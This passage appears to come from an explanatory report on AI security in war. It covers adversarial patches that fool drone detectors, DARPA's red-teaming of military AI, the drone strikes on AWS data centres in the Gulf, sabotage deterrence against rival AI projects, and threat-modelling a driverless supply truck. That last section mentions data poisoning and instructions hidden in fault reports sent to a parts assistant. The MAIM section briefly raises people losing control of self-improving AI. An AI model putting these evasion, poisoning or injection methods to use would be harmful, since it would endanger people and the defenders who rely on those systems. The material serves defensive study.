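which is 13.3 per cent for 21 attempts. The simulations had predicted 12.1 per cent, so the photographs don't show that the patches did any worse in print. They might have done so, but 21 pictures are too few to tell. The researchers also warn against applying the limit to full-size vehicles outdoors.

Their simulations help explain why these attacks are so fragile. Against one model that outlines vehicles pixel by pixel, the patch succeeded 69 per cent of the time from 19 to 30 metres above, but under 4 per cent from 50 to 63 metres. It also stopped working when the camera was well off to one side. Against ordinary detectors, it did at most 2.6 percentage points better than a plain marking of the same size.

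Having to work everywhere weakens a patch most. When Shrestha and colleagues designed a patch for one particular picture, with no limit on its colours, it hid 47 per cent of the vehicle outside the area it covered. A patch that had to work on every vehicle and from every position hid only 6.5 per cent. A truck driver can't change the sticker on the roof whenever a drone moves, but *Dynamic Adversarial Patch for Evading Object Detection Models* (2020) describes a car fitted with flat screens that switched patterns as the camera moved. The screens misled an older detector in up to 90 per cent of video frames, but their glow would make a truck easy for a human to spot, especially at night.

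*VFACamou* (2026) similarly notes that clothing patterns that hide soldiers from a drone's software tend to attract people's attention. It tries to design patterns that also blend into the background, which a soldier facing both drones and snipers would need.

### Ten chances to see a truck

Researchers usually report how a patch affects single pictures, but a drone takes many. Suppose a patch reduces the chance of detecting a truck in each frame from 90 per cent to 30 per cent. If the frames were independent, the chance that the drone would detect the truck at least once in ten frames would be

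1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.97

or 97 per cent. But ten frames taken in less than half a second are nearly the same picture, and a patch that works in one will probably work in the next. If they were identical, the chance would stay at 30 per cent. The real figure lies somewhere between the two, and it rises as the drone moves and sees the truck from new angles.

However, the drone may need more than one detection to attack. If its software requires at least three detections in ten frames, the patch cuts the chance of reaching that threshold from almost certain to about 62 per cent, even when the frames are independent. Requiring more detections makes the weapon less likely to attack something by mistake, but it also makes a mediocre patch more useful.

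The defender can also check the video for objects that behave oddly over time, as Woo and Lee suggest. A truck that keeps vanishing from the detector's output and reappearing further along the road is suspicious. An infrared camera or radar can provide a separate check, because a pattern of coloured ink won't necessarily change a truck's heat or radar reflection.

### AI-guided drones in Ukraine

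Both sides in Ukraine adopted AI guidance largely because of jamming. A cheap drone often loses its radio link in the last few hundred metres of its flight, close to the enemy's jammers. With on-board guidance, the operator marks a target while the link still works, and the drone then follows it on its own. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a US research institute, estimated in 2025 that this raised the share of drones that hit their target from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. Such estimates come mostly from people who build or use the drones, so they may be optimistic.

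Some drones depend less on human operators. Ukraine's military intelligence agency said in June 2025 that Russia's V2U drone could search for targets on its own and navigate by comparing camera images with stored images of the ground. According to Euromaidan Press, the drones Ukraine used to attack Russian air bases that month switched to planned routes and AI when they lost contact.

Jamming can't stop a drone that no longer needs a signal, so troops have gone back to physical defences. They hang nets over roads, weld cages onto vehicles, make smoke and shoot the drones down. Many also use drones controlled through a trailing fibre-optic cable, which jamming can't stop either.

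An adversarial patch may not help much against a drone whose operator has already marked the target. Most patches stop a detector from recognising a vehicle, but a tracker mainly has to find the same-looking object in the next frame. A brightly coloured patch on the roof might even make that easier. Patches are more likely to work against drones that search for targets by themselves. These drones are still a small part of the war, though probably a growing one.

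### Cheap tricks and clever patterns

Many researchers think armies should worry more about jamming and decoys than about optimised patterns. Hartnett and colleagues argue that an attack is worth studying only if nothing easier would achieve the same result. For instance, someone who wants a driverless car to miss a stop sign could design a sticker to fool it, but covering the sign with a sheet is easier.

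Evidence from Ukraine suggests that jamming and decoys can work against guided weapons. The Washington Post reported in May 2024 that Russian jamming had cut the success rate of Excalibur, a satellite-guided artillery shell, to below 10 per cent, according to Ukrainian assessments. In 2022 the same newspaper reported a Ukrainian official's claim that wooden copies of rocket launchers had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles. If so, Russia used missiles worth millions of dollars on decoys. There is no comparable public evidence that a patch optimised to fool an AI system has protected a target in a war.

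A patch costs almost nothing to copy once designed, weighs less than a decoy, and may become more useful as jamming becomes less so. But the designer needs to know a good deal about the enemy's detector, and the enemy can replace that detector with a software update. Armies that fear AI-guided drones would probably do better to spend first on nets, smoke and decoys, and on paint and tyres, which are cheap and don't depend on the details of one model.

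### What the Pentagon tests

DARPA has run two programmes on attacks like these. One, Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), looked for defences and better ways to test them. *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026) cites it as evidence that defence researchers take this gap in testing seriously. GARD did not produce a general defence against deception. Its most lasting results were tools, including free testing software and a collection of more than 1,000 photographs of printed patches in public places.

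It also left open how well such attacks would work in battle. According to DARPA's *SABER*, nobody has demonstrated them in operational settings, so the risks to AI systems on the battlefield "remain largely unknown". SABER, the newer programme, is meant to assess those risks by building a team that attacks American military AI in realistic exercises. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025) lists eight points of attack, from the surroundings that a sensor records to the model itself.

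The team will first try to slow down a driverless ground vehicle and then to make a drone fail its mission. Nathaniel Bastian, who manages the programme, told SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that self-driving military trucks present a new set of weaknesses to explore (see "Building a threat model for a driverless supply truck"). Each exercise lasts nine months and includes four experiments. The programme scores the attackers by

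*R* = 1 / (*w*₁*P* + *w*₂*T* + *w*₃*C*)

where *P* is the vehicle's speed under attack divided by its normal speed, *T* and *C* are the time and cost of preparing the attack on a common scale, and the weights *w* add up to one. Suppose a patch slows a vehicle from 20 to 8 kilometres per hour but takes a lot of preparation, so that *T* is 0.8 and *C* is 0.6. Throwing mud at the camera slows it only to 10, but *T* and *C* are both 0.1. With weights of ½, ¼ and ¼, the patch scores 1.8 and the mud 3.3. The formula therefore gives cheap tricks a fair chance.

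But SABER won't show whether jamming matters more than patches, because it covers jamming only when it makes the AI itself go wrong, not when it simply cuts a radio link. According to DARPA (2025), it covers models that recognise things and steer vehicles, but not language models.

*BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (Military & Aerospace Electronics) reports a $3.9 million contract for BAE Systems. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (SAM Daily, 2026) dates the contract to 1 February 2026. If the programme's 24 months began then, the ground vehicle exercise should end in about February 2027 and the drone exercise in late 2027. No results are public yet.

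The 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons already requires tests showing that a weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts and uses countermeasures. But in March 2025, Bastian said that the Pentagon had no established process for attacking its AI systems in realistic tests, no suitable testing ground and no proper guidelines for certifying the test teams. Two months later, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the office that oversees operational testing to shrink by about half. SIGNAL Media lists that office among SABER's partners.

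### When the weapon hits somebody else

A missile that misses its target can hit something else. In August 2025 a drone crashed in a field in Estonia, and Estonian officials said it was probably a Ukrainian drone bound for Russia that Russian jamming had sent off course. Nobody was hurt, but a drone that crashed into a block of flats could kill the people inside.

Jamming can also remove a human from the decision to attack. If a drone loses its link and continues on its own, nobody can call it off when a school bus drives into view. A safer design would let it continue only towards a target that a person has already approved, and otherwise make it turn back or land somewhere empty. With this design, jamming will stop some drones that might have found a legitimate target.

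Making a detector more sensitive to disguised vehicles can also put more civilians at risk. Suppose an area contains 10 disguised military trucks and 1,000 civilian ones, and a detector recognises 30 per cent of the military trucks while mistaking 1 per cent of the civilian ones for military. It flags 3 military trucks and 10 civilian ones. If the army lowers the detection threshold so that the detector finds 70 per cent of the military trucks but also flags 5 per cent of the civilian ones, it flags 7 military trucks and 50 civilian ones. The army may welcome finding more than twice as many targets, even though five times as many civilian drivers are at risk.

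A second sensor can remove many of these mistakes, and so can a human check if the person has time to look. Someone who has to approve 57 targets in ten minutes has about ten seconds for each.

### Lawful tricks and unlawful ones

The law of war allows armies to deceive each other. The 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions expressly permits camouflage, decoys and false information. An army may lawfully put tyres on a bomber, build a wooden rocket launcher or use a false signal to send a missile into an empty field. A patch that merely stops a detector from noticing a tank is a form of camouflage.

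The treaty forbids perfidy, which means killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by tricking them into believing that the law protects somebody or something. Soldiers commit perfidy if they pretend to be civilians to get close and open fire. Putting a red cross on an ammunition truck is unlawful even if nobody dies, because the treaty separately bans misuse of that emblem. Russia and Ukraine are both parties to the treaty. The United States is not, but its military manual also prohibits killing or wounding by perfidy.

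AI makes it harder to judge whether one kind of deception is perfidy. Suppose a tank has a pattern that looks like ordinary camouflage to people but makes a drone's software classify the tank as an ambulance. The drone holds its fire, and the tank crew drives up and kills the drone's operators. No court has settled whether this is perfidy. Calling it perfidy makes more sense, because the drone's owners trained it to spare ambulances because the law requires them to, and the crew used that restraint to kill them. One could argue instead that the crew deceived only a machine, which has no trust to betray. If such tricks became common, armies would have good reason to stop programming their weapons to recognise ambulances.

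An army must also take feasible precautions to protect civilians under its control when it places decoys. An inflatable tank in an empty field is fine, but one outside an occupied block of flats would be hard to justify. Disguising a civilian bus as a missile launcher to draw fire away from a real launcher would use the passengers as human shields, which is illegal.

Being deceived doesn't excuse the attacker either. Commanders have to do everything feasible to check that a target is military, and to call off an attack if the target turns out not to be. A commander who knows that a few tyres or a painted outline can fool a weapon has less excuse for letting it choose targets near civilians without a human check.

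## Military strikes on data centres

A drone with its own on-board model can keep working after it loses its radio link, but larger AI systems usually run in data centres, which may be thousands of kilometres from their users. An enemy that can't deceive such a system (see "Deceiving AI-guided weapons and military vehicles") can try to destroy the data centre. On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones hit two commercial data centres, apparently the first time a country had deliberately attacked one in a war.

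### The strikes in the Gulf

The United States and Israel had begun bombing Iran the day before. Iran fired hundreds of drones and missiles at neighbouring states. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* reports that Shahed 136 drones struck two AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates. In its first notice, which 404 Media quoted, AWS said only that "objects" had struck a data centre, "creating sparks and fire". Firefighters cut the power, including the backup generators, while they put out the fire.

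A third data centre, in Bahrain, began to fail early the next morning. AWS first blamed "a localized power issue", according to Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), an archive of the company's notices. Less than a day later, AWS confirmed that drones had damaged all three sites. The drone in Bahrain had landed near the data centre, and it's unclear whether the data centre was the target. The strikes damaged the buildings and their power supply, and the water used to fight the fires caused further damage.

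AWS groups its data centres into regions and divides each region into availability zones, which should be able to take over from one another. The UAE region has three zones, and the strikes crippled two. The third kept running, but some of its services had problems because they depended on the other two. Customers had trouble with rented computers, stored files, databases and the control panel they needed to move their work elsewhere. NDTV names three large banks, the payments firm Hubpay and the ride-hailing service Careem among the businesses affected.

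AWS first expected repairs in Bahrain to take "many hours", then at least a day. By 30 April it had suspended bills for customers in Bahrain and the UAE and was telling them to expect several more months of disruption, according to Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage* (2026). A second Bahrain zone had failed that month, taking the whole region offline. Most customers had already moved by 15 September, when AWS said that it could not recover anything stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones, as Markovic (2026) reports in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*.

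Iran has claimed more damage than anyone has confirmed. On 21 July its Revolutionary Guard said it had destroyed Amazon's main site in Bahrain with cruise missiles, in retaliation for a US strike on a nuclear power plant under construction. TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) found no independent evidence of this, and Amazon's Bahrain region had already been offline for months, so the outage could not confirm the strike. Ynetnews' *Iran claims strike on Amazon data center in Bahrain, threatens more attacks* quotes another statement, in which the Guard said it had "attacked and destroyed" an Amazon centre there in retaliation for assassinations.

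Like Iran, the US and Israel attacked data centres, bombing at least two in Tehran on 5 March, according to *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (Moffet and Travers, 2026). SMEX, a digital rights group, says one of them reportedly had links to the Revolutionary Guard.

### Power, cooling and backups

An attacker can stop a data centre without hitting its computers. They turn nearly all of their electricity into heat, and the machines that remove it often stand in the open, as do the generators. Suppose a hall contains 10,000 cubic metres of air, which weighs about 12,000 kilograms, and its computers use 10 megawatts. It takes about 1,000 joules to warm a kilogram of air by one degree. If the cooling stops and all the heat stays in the air, the temperature rises by

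10,000,000 / (12,000 × 1,000) ≈ 0.8 degrees per second

Metal and concrete would absorb much of this heat, but the operator would still have only minutes to shut the computers down. Kahn (2026) points out in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* that most data centres have fences, guards and cameras to keep out intruders on foot, but these are little use against drones. Network links are another weak point. Seventeen undersea cables pass through the Red Sea, carrying most of the data traffic between Europe, Asia and Africa.

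Backup zones work well against accidents, which seldom destroy two buildings at once. Suppose each of three zones has a 1 per cent chance of burning down in a given year. If the fires are independent, the chance of losing at least two is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

or about 1 in 3,400. But an enemy who attacks one zone will probably attack the others. If there is also a 1 per cent chance of a war in which an enemy destroys two or more, the total risk is over 30 times as high. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that losing two zones together defeated the standard recovery plans, and that customers were responsible for their own remote backups.

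If the online shop had run its assistant in one of the damaged UAE zones and kept a spare copy in the other, both would have stopped. A copy in Europe would have kept running, although some countries require companies to keep certain data inside the country.

A company moving to another data centre after a strike would need just over nine days to copy a petabyte of data (a million gigabytes) over a connection of 10 gigabits per second. An AI service also needs suitable chips at the new site. Justin Copie, who runs a company that works with AWS, says people don't realise how scarce computing capacity for AI is (Haranas, 2026, *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*).

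### Civilian and military users in one building

A cloud company rents computers in the same building to many customers. If an army analyses drone footage in one room and a hospital's appointment assistant runs in the next, a cooling failure would stop both. Models on board vehicles would keep working, but the army would have to run its larger models elsewhere, and the hospital would have to move its assistant too.

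Nobody has shown that the Gulf strikes interrupted any military AI. Iran said that the data centres supported its enemies' military and intelligence work. Kahn reports that the US military uses AWS, including to run Anthropic's Claude for some intelligence tasks, and that AWS declined to comment on Iran's claim. The military's use of AWS does not establish that it used the data centres that were hit.

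Just Security found no public evidence that any army used the Gulf data centres. US rules require cloud contractors to keep military data in the United States or on Defense Department premises unless an official approves an exception. If forces in the region used the Gulf sites, they more likely ran AI there than stored files, because nearby computers can respond faster.

Iran also had reasons to attack data centres whether or not the military used them. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, published by the British defence research institute RUSI, suggests that Iran wanted to hurt America's Gulf allies, use up their air defences and impose economic costs. Striking a data centre full of banking records would serve those purposes well.

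### When a data centre is a lawful target

Under the law of war, an attacker may strike an object only if it makes "an effective contribution to military action" and damaging it offers "a definite military advantage". Iran, Israel and the United States have not joined the 1977 treaty that contains this test, but the test binds them as customary law. The attacker must consider how an army is using the data centre or will use it. A contract between the army and the data centre's owner isn't enough to justify a strike, and neither is the data centre having once been used to train a military model. If there is doubt, the prevailing view is that the attacker must treat the data centre as civilian.

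Iranian state television said the strikes were meant "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting the enemy. Taken literally, that would be an admission that the strikes were illegal, because an attacker has to establish a target's role before attacking it. The Intercept (2026) describes the aim as highlighting that role, so "identify" may be a mistranslation.

Lawyers disagree about data centres that have both military and civilian users. Suppose an army rents 5 of a data centre's 100 server rooms, and a missile would destroy all of them. The United States and Israel hold that the whole building becomes a military target, so the attacker need not count damage to the other 95 rooms as civilian harm. The International Committee of the Red Cross says the attacker must count it, and must not attack if the civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military gain. It also expects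 the attacker to use a more precise method if one is feasible, such as a cyberattack on the army's servers.

Under either view, the attacker must consider foreseeable deaths and injuries, including those of patients if a hospital's systems fail. Inconvenience alone doesn't count, so the attacker need not consider a banking app that stops working for a day unless the outage leads to something like severe hunger. Lawyers also dispute whether data is an object that an attack can damage. If it isn't, the permanent loss of customers' files in Bahrain might not count as harm, though the loss of the servers would.

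Moffet and Travers conclude that Iran's strikes were probably war crimes, because nothing suggests that the sites had a military use. They add that even if the sites did, a drone can't hit only the military servers, so the attack might still be indiscriminate. They lack the information to judge the strikes on Tehran. Just Security is more cautious and says the Gulf strikes were unlawful if no army was using the sites. Iran has published no evidence that one was, but a firm verdict would require records that Amazon and the armies involved have not released.

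The duty to protect civilians, which limits where an army can put decoys, also applies to military work in commercial data centres. Moffet and Travers argue that this duty requires governments to physically separate military and civilian computing. South Korea has a data centre just for defence, and Microsoft reserves two cloud regions for the Pentagon, in Iowa and Virginia. But dedicated buildings cost more, and Israel argues that commercial clouds offer computing power it couldn't otherwise get. Bombing a purely military data centre is also easier to justify, which gives the army a reason to hide it and may worry people who live nearby.

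### Protection since the strikes

Most of the confirmed protective measures since March have involved moving data rather than defending buildings. AWS urged customers to copy their files to other regions, changed its storage software to work despite the missing zones and began replacing the damaged equipment. It has promised an update on Bahrain in early 2027.

Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reports that the UAE is considering underground data centres. These would protect the computers from drones, but some of the cooling equipment would probably stay exposed because the heat still has to escape. Kahn reports that Chris McGuire, a former White House technology official, suggested that data centres in the Gulf might need missile defences. Interceptors could help, but data centres would have to compete with cities and air bases for a limited supply.

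Iran has also threatened Stargate UAE, a planned AI data centre in Abu Dhabi that OpenAI is helping to back. As of September, OpenAI had not signed a lease for its expected share of the wider complex. Developers announced the project in May 2025, so much of the delay came before the strikes, though the lack of a lease might still be a sign of caution.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

Iran attacked the data centres as part of a wider war. Some strategists expect states to threaten such attacks in peacetime to stop a rival's AI research. In March 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argued that these threats could keep the peace for some years. They called the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

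The argument begins with superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people at nearly every mental task. If only one state had it, that state might develop weapons that could overwhelm its rivals, perhaps even their nuclear forces. The rivals couldn't trust a promise not to use them. The most likely route to superintelligence is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research by themselves and each generation builds a better one. People might lose control of the resulting AI, which would endanger the state's allies as well as its enemies.

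Other states would therefore want to stop a recursion, and the three authors think they could. The research depends on huge data centres that are hard to bury, a fragile supply of chips and companies with weak security. A rival could start with covert sabotage, go on to open cyberattacks and bomb the data centres only as a last resort. A state that expected these attacks would have good reason not to start a recursion.

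Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of revenge after an attack, whereas MAIM relies on the threat of a strike before a rival finishes its AI project. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) use this difference to answer critics who say that a victim might not know who sabotaged it. They argue that the threat can still work because a state that expects sabotage will be cautious whoever carries it out.

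A harder problem is knowing when a rival is close. Jason Ross Arnold points out, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), that spies can count chips and data centres but may miss a better training method. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised US officials in January 2025 because it had needed much less computing than American models. Suppose an unnecessary attack would cost a state *C* and letting its rival win would cost it *L*. If *p* is the chance that the rival is about to succeed, and an attack would certainly stop it, attacking looks worthwhile when

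*p* > *C*/*L*

If losing would be 50 times as bad as a needless attack, the state should attack once *p* passes 2 per cent, even though the rival is almost certainly nowhere near success. The rival can make the same calculation, which gives it a reason to attack first.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor information makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that inspections and regular talks would improve that information. They also expect a recursion to take months or years, which would leave enough time to respond. Another critic, David Abecassis, thinks it could take days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja are right that the fear would exist without MAIM, but a government that has publicly threatened to sabotage a recursion may find it harder to wait for better evidence.

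Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. They argue that a state loses its programme whether it gives it up or has it sabotaged, so it may as well continue and hope to avoid sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the state would still have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down, and that ignoring a series of smaller attacks would reveal its intentions. Their answer is reasonable if those attacks stay small. Rehman and colleagues also warn that a state might attack too early because of poor intelligence.

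Spreading computing across more sites could weaken the threat further. Arnold notes that at least a dozen American labs are developing advanced models, some of them at several sites. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggested that AI-assisted inspections could help once development becomes less centralised, but Arnold objects that these tools don't exist yet. For now, the largest projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, which is hard to scatter or hide. But destroying a site doesn't destroy copies of its data kept elsewhere. Most AWS customers resumed work in other regions, and a developer with a spare copy of its model weights could do the same if it found enough chips.

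The Gulf strikes support the claim that data centres are easy to damage. They are poor evidence about deterrence, because the war had already begun and nobody has reported that the Amazon sites were training an advanced model.

MAIM also requires AI projects to remain vulnerable. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that the standoff would be stable only if each side could see enough of the other's work and could sabotage it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if better security ruled out covert sabotage and cyberattacks, only the threat of missiles would be left. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore advise states not to protect their projects in ways that a rival could see as a drastic escalation. But AI companies need much of the same protection against thieves (see "Spying on AI companies and copying their models"). After the strikes on data centres in the Gulf, governments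 are also unlikely to leave their own exposed to reassure a rival.

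## Building a threat model for a driverless supply truck

No army can prepare equally well for deceived sensors, stolen passwords, poisoned data and missiles, so it has to decide which threats to prioritise. A threat model is a written account of who might attack a system, what they want, what access and skill they have, and which attacks they might therefore try. To build one, engineers diagram the system, mark who can reach each part, list the possible attacks, rank them and choose defences. They revisit each step whenever something important changes.

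Suppose an army has bought 40 supply trucks that drive themselves from a port to eight inland bases. They carry fuel and food, have no crew and usually travel alone. A few operators at the depot monitor them by radio. This example and all its figures are invented.

### Drawing the truck

A useful diagram traces information from where it enters the system to where it causes movement. Cameras, a laser scanner and a satellite receiver send data to the truck's computer. A model on that computer recognises roads, people and obstacles, and ordinary control code uses the results to steer and brake.

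The truck also depends on a lot that isn't on board, which many people would leave out of the diagram. When the model identifies something with low confidence, the truck sends a picture of it to the depot. A contractor's staff label the picture, engineers retrain the model, and a server sends the new version to all 40 trucks. Technicians plug laptops into the trucks to find faults. Suppliers book deliveries through a website, and an assistant based on a language model reads fault reports and orders spare parts.

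| Part | Who can reach it | What they might do |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras, scanner and satellite receiver | Anyone near the road | Block, jam or deceive them |
| Radio link | Anyone within range | Jam it or imitate the operators |
| On-board computer | Technicians, and whoever captures a truck | Tamper with it or copy the model weights |
| Update server | A few engineers, and anyone with their passwords | Send a malicious update to every truck |
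| Training pictures | The contractor's staff, and indirectly anyone the cameras film | Poison the next model |
| Supplier website | Anyone on the internet | Break in and look for a way to the update server |
| Parts assistant | Anyone who can file a fault report | Hide instructions in the report (see "Criminal attacks on coding assistants and AI agents") |

The drawing also shows an attack route that a list of parts would not. An enemy with no access to the army's computers could leave the same odd-looking crate beside a road every day. The trucks would send pictures of it to the depot, the contractor would label it harmless, and the next model would learn to drive past such crates. The enemy could then put a mine in one. The self-updating detector that Barreno and colleagues described had a similar weakness.

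### Attack trees

An attack tree starts with one thing the attacker wants and branches into the ways of getting it. Some branches are alternatives, so the attacker needs only one, while others are steps, all of which the attacker has to complete. The security specialist Bruce Schneier popularised the method in 1999.

If the goal is to stop one truck, the tree might have three main branches:

- Block the road: $200
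- Send the truck the wrong way: jam the satellite signal ($5,000) and disguise the landmarks that its cameras use instead ($3,000)
- Install a malicious update: get an engineer's password ($20,000) and write an update that the truck will accept ($50,000)

The attacker adds up the costs of steps that go together and picks the cheapest alternative:

min(200, 5,000 + 3,000, 20,000 + 50,000) = $200

Suppose the army sends out patrols that keep the roads clear. The cheapest attack now costs $8,000, and doubling the patrols won't raise that figure, because the attacker has given up on roadblocks. Engineers who improve one defence without looking at the other branches can waste a lot of money.

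The answer depends heavily on the goal at the top of the tree. An attacker who wants to keep all 40 trucks off the road for a week can't rely on roadblocks, because soldiers will clear them within hours. A malicious update could stop the trucks for that long at the same $70,000 cost as before, or $1,750 per truck. The army therefore needs a separate tree for each goal an attacker might have, including stealing the cargo, copying the model and making a truck run somebody over.

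An attack tree contains only the attacks its makers thought of. People who build trucks tend to think of attacks on the truck itself, and may overlook one by a contractor who labels the training images.

### Checking the list against ATLAS and NIST

A published catalogue can help fill the gaps. MITRE, a non-profit organisation that runs research centres for the US government, maintains one for AI called ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems). It lists tactics, which are the attacker's aims at each stage of an attack, and the techniques for achieving them. One tactic is getting some kind of access to the model. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) reports 15 tactics, 66 techniques and 33 case studies as of September 2025.

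The same version began to grade the evidence for each technique. A "feasible" technique has worked in research, a "demonstrated" one has worked in a realistic test, and a "realized" one has been part of a real attack. The grades would help the truck's engineers avoid spending a month on an attack that has only worked in a laboratory while ignoring one that criminals already use. But a low grade is only weak evidence that a technique can be ignored, because armies seldom publish the attacks they have tried on each other.

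A copy of ATLAS goes out of date quickly. MITRE (2026) reported in May that it had switched to monthly releases and that one project had helped add more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques. Much of the new material covers language models and agents, so engineers working from the September 2025 list would probably miss attacks on the parts assistant.

ATLAS covers attacks on AI, but most of the truck's supporting equipment is ordinary computing, which MITRE covers in an older and larger catalogue called ATT&CK. MITRE ATT&CK's *Updates* (2026) counted 227 techniques against company networks that October and another 78 against industrial control systems, which run machinery such as pumps and power stations. The update server and the supplier website count as company networks. Neither catalogue covers simple physical obstacles, such as a fallen tree, that can also stop the truck.

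The 2025 taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is better for finding whole categories of attack that a team has overlooked. Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks by the kind of machine learning, the stage of the system's life, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. For a model that recognises things, the attacker's main goals are to make it useless, make it give wrong answers and extract private information.

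The truck's engineers could draw a grid with those three goals across the top and two stages, training and use, down the side, then look for empty boxes. Within minutes they would fill the box for wrong answers during use, because roadside deception belongs there. They might well leave the box for private information empty, even though an enemy who captured the model could try to work out which roads and bases the army had photographed for training.

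The taxonomy gives no estimate of how often any attack happens, and it concentrates on the learned part of a system. It has also changed much less than ATLAS. NIST's page for the taxonomy, by Vassilev and colleagues, lists a corrected file posted in April 2025 and a June note that a future version will fix another error.

### Ranking three opponents

The engineers have now identified far more attacks than they can afford to prevent. A common way to rank them is to estimate the yearly loss from each opponent by multiplying the expected number of attempts by the chance of success and the cost of a successful attack.

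Three opponents will do for an example. A dismissed technician might try to disable trucks with access that nobody cancelled (see "Sabotage by aggrieved and dismissed staff"). A criminal gang might break into the update server and demand a ransom for the whole fleet. An enemy army would attack trucks on the road, but only if there is a war. The engineers guess that a technician makes an attempt once in 20 years, the gang tries twice a year and the enemy would try 50 times in a year of war:

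Technician: 0.05 × 0.4 × $2 million = $40,000

Gang: 2 × 0.02 × $5 million = $200,000

Enemy army: 50 × 0.1 × $1 million × 2% chance of war = $100,000

On these figures the gang ranks first, so the army's engineers should start with the update server. If the yearly chance of war is 5 per cent instead of 2, the enemy army's figure becomes $250,000 and the enemy army ranks first. The ranking therefore depends on whether the chance of war is slightly above or below 4 per cent, and no general or diplomat can estimate it that precisely.

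### Why such sums mislead

Records don't help much with rare events. Suppose the country has been at peace for 50 years. The method that put a ceiling on the success rate of 21 failed patch photographs (see "Deceiving AI-guided weapons and military vehicles") gives the highest yearly chance of war that is still plausible at 95 per cent confidence:

1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 5.8 per cent

Half a century of peace is therefore compatible with a yearly risk of war of either 2 per cent or 5 per cent. This ceiling also assumes that the risk is the same every year, which is false for a country whose neighbour has just moved troops to the border.

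The average also doesn't match the loss in any actual year. The enemy army costs the truck fleet nothing in peacetime and about $5 million in a year of war, so a budget that sets aside $100,000 a year would be too large in most years and far too small in a war. And the $1 million figure for a lost truck leaves out the effect on the soldiers at the base who were waiting for the fuel.

Unlike floods or worn-out brakes, opponents also respond to what the defender does. The calculation assumes that each of the enemy's 50 attempts has a 10 per cent chance of success, so about five succeed. But an enemy who finds a trick that works will use it again. If the trick stops nine trucks in ten until the engineers find a fix, the 50 attempts could cost $45 million. Likewise, if the army makes the update server much harder to enter, the gang will try the supplier website or the contractor rather than keep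 failing twice a year.

Attacks combine as well. The technician's row assumes that he does the damage himself, and the gang's row assumes that it starts with no access. Suppose he sells the gang his password. The gang now has his 40 per cent chance of success and can still hold the whole fleet to ransom:

0.05 × 0.4 × $5 million = $100,000

That is two and a half times the technician's own figure, and neither row shows it. The engineers could add a row for it, and another for an enemy army that hires the gang, but they could hardly list every possible alliance.

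The sums still work reasonably well for frequent, minor losses with decent records, such as fuel theft at the depot. They also force people to write down guesses they would otherwise keep to themselves, so a colleague who thinks the 2 per cent figure for the gang is absurd can challenge it.

### Planning for the worst plausible attacker

The army could instead ask how strong an attacker each part has to withstand, without estimating how often one will attack. The best-known scale for this comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the research institute RAND. The scale grades attackers by the resources they can put into a single operation.

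| Grade | Typical attacker | People and time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | One person for several days | Up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional looking for easy targets | One person for several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicate, or an insider | Ten people for several months | Up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state agency on a routine operation | 100 people for a year | Up to $10 million |
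| 5 | Most capable states on a top priority | 1,000 people for years | Up to $1 billion |

The five security levels match the five attacker grades, so a system at level 3 should probably stop a grade 3 attacker. In the truck's threat model, the gang and the technician would both be grade 3, and the enemy army's cyber unit would be grade 4 or 5.

With this method, the engineers need only agree that a war is plausible, that the enemy would then attack the update server and that one successful attack there could stop every truck. They don't need to know whether the chance of war is 2 or 5 per cent. They would protect the server against grade 4 and could give the supplier website less protection, provided that nobody can get from the website to the server.

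The drawback is cost. A planner can always imagine a stronger attacker, and protecting a minor system such as canteen bookings against 1,000 spies would use up money the army needs for trucks. RAND leaves the owner to decide which attackers are plausible. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a 2026 extension of the scheme, describes itself as "conditional rather than prescriptive", meaning that it sets out what it would probably take to stop a given attacker once the owner has chosen one.

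The grades also suit theft better than sabotage, because Nevo and colleagues wrote them to protect model weights. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary from a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, counts 38 ways to attack weights. Someone who only wants to stop a truck doesn't need any of them. A grade 1 attacker with $200 and a chainsaw can block a road as well as a state can.

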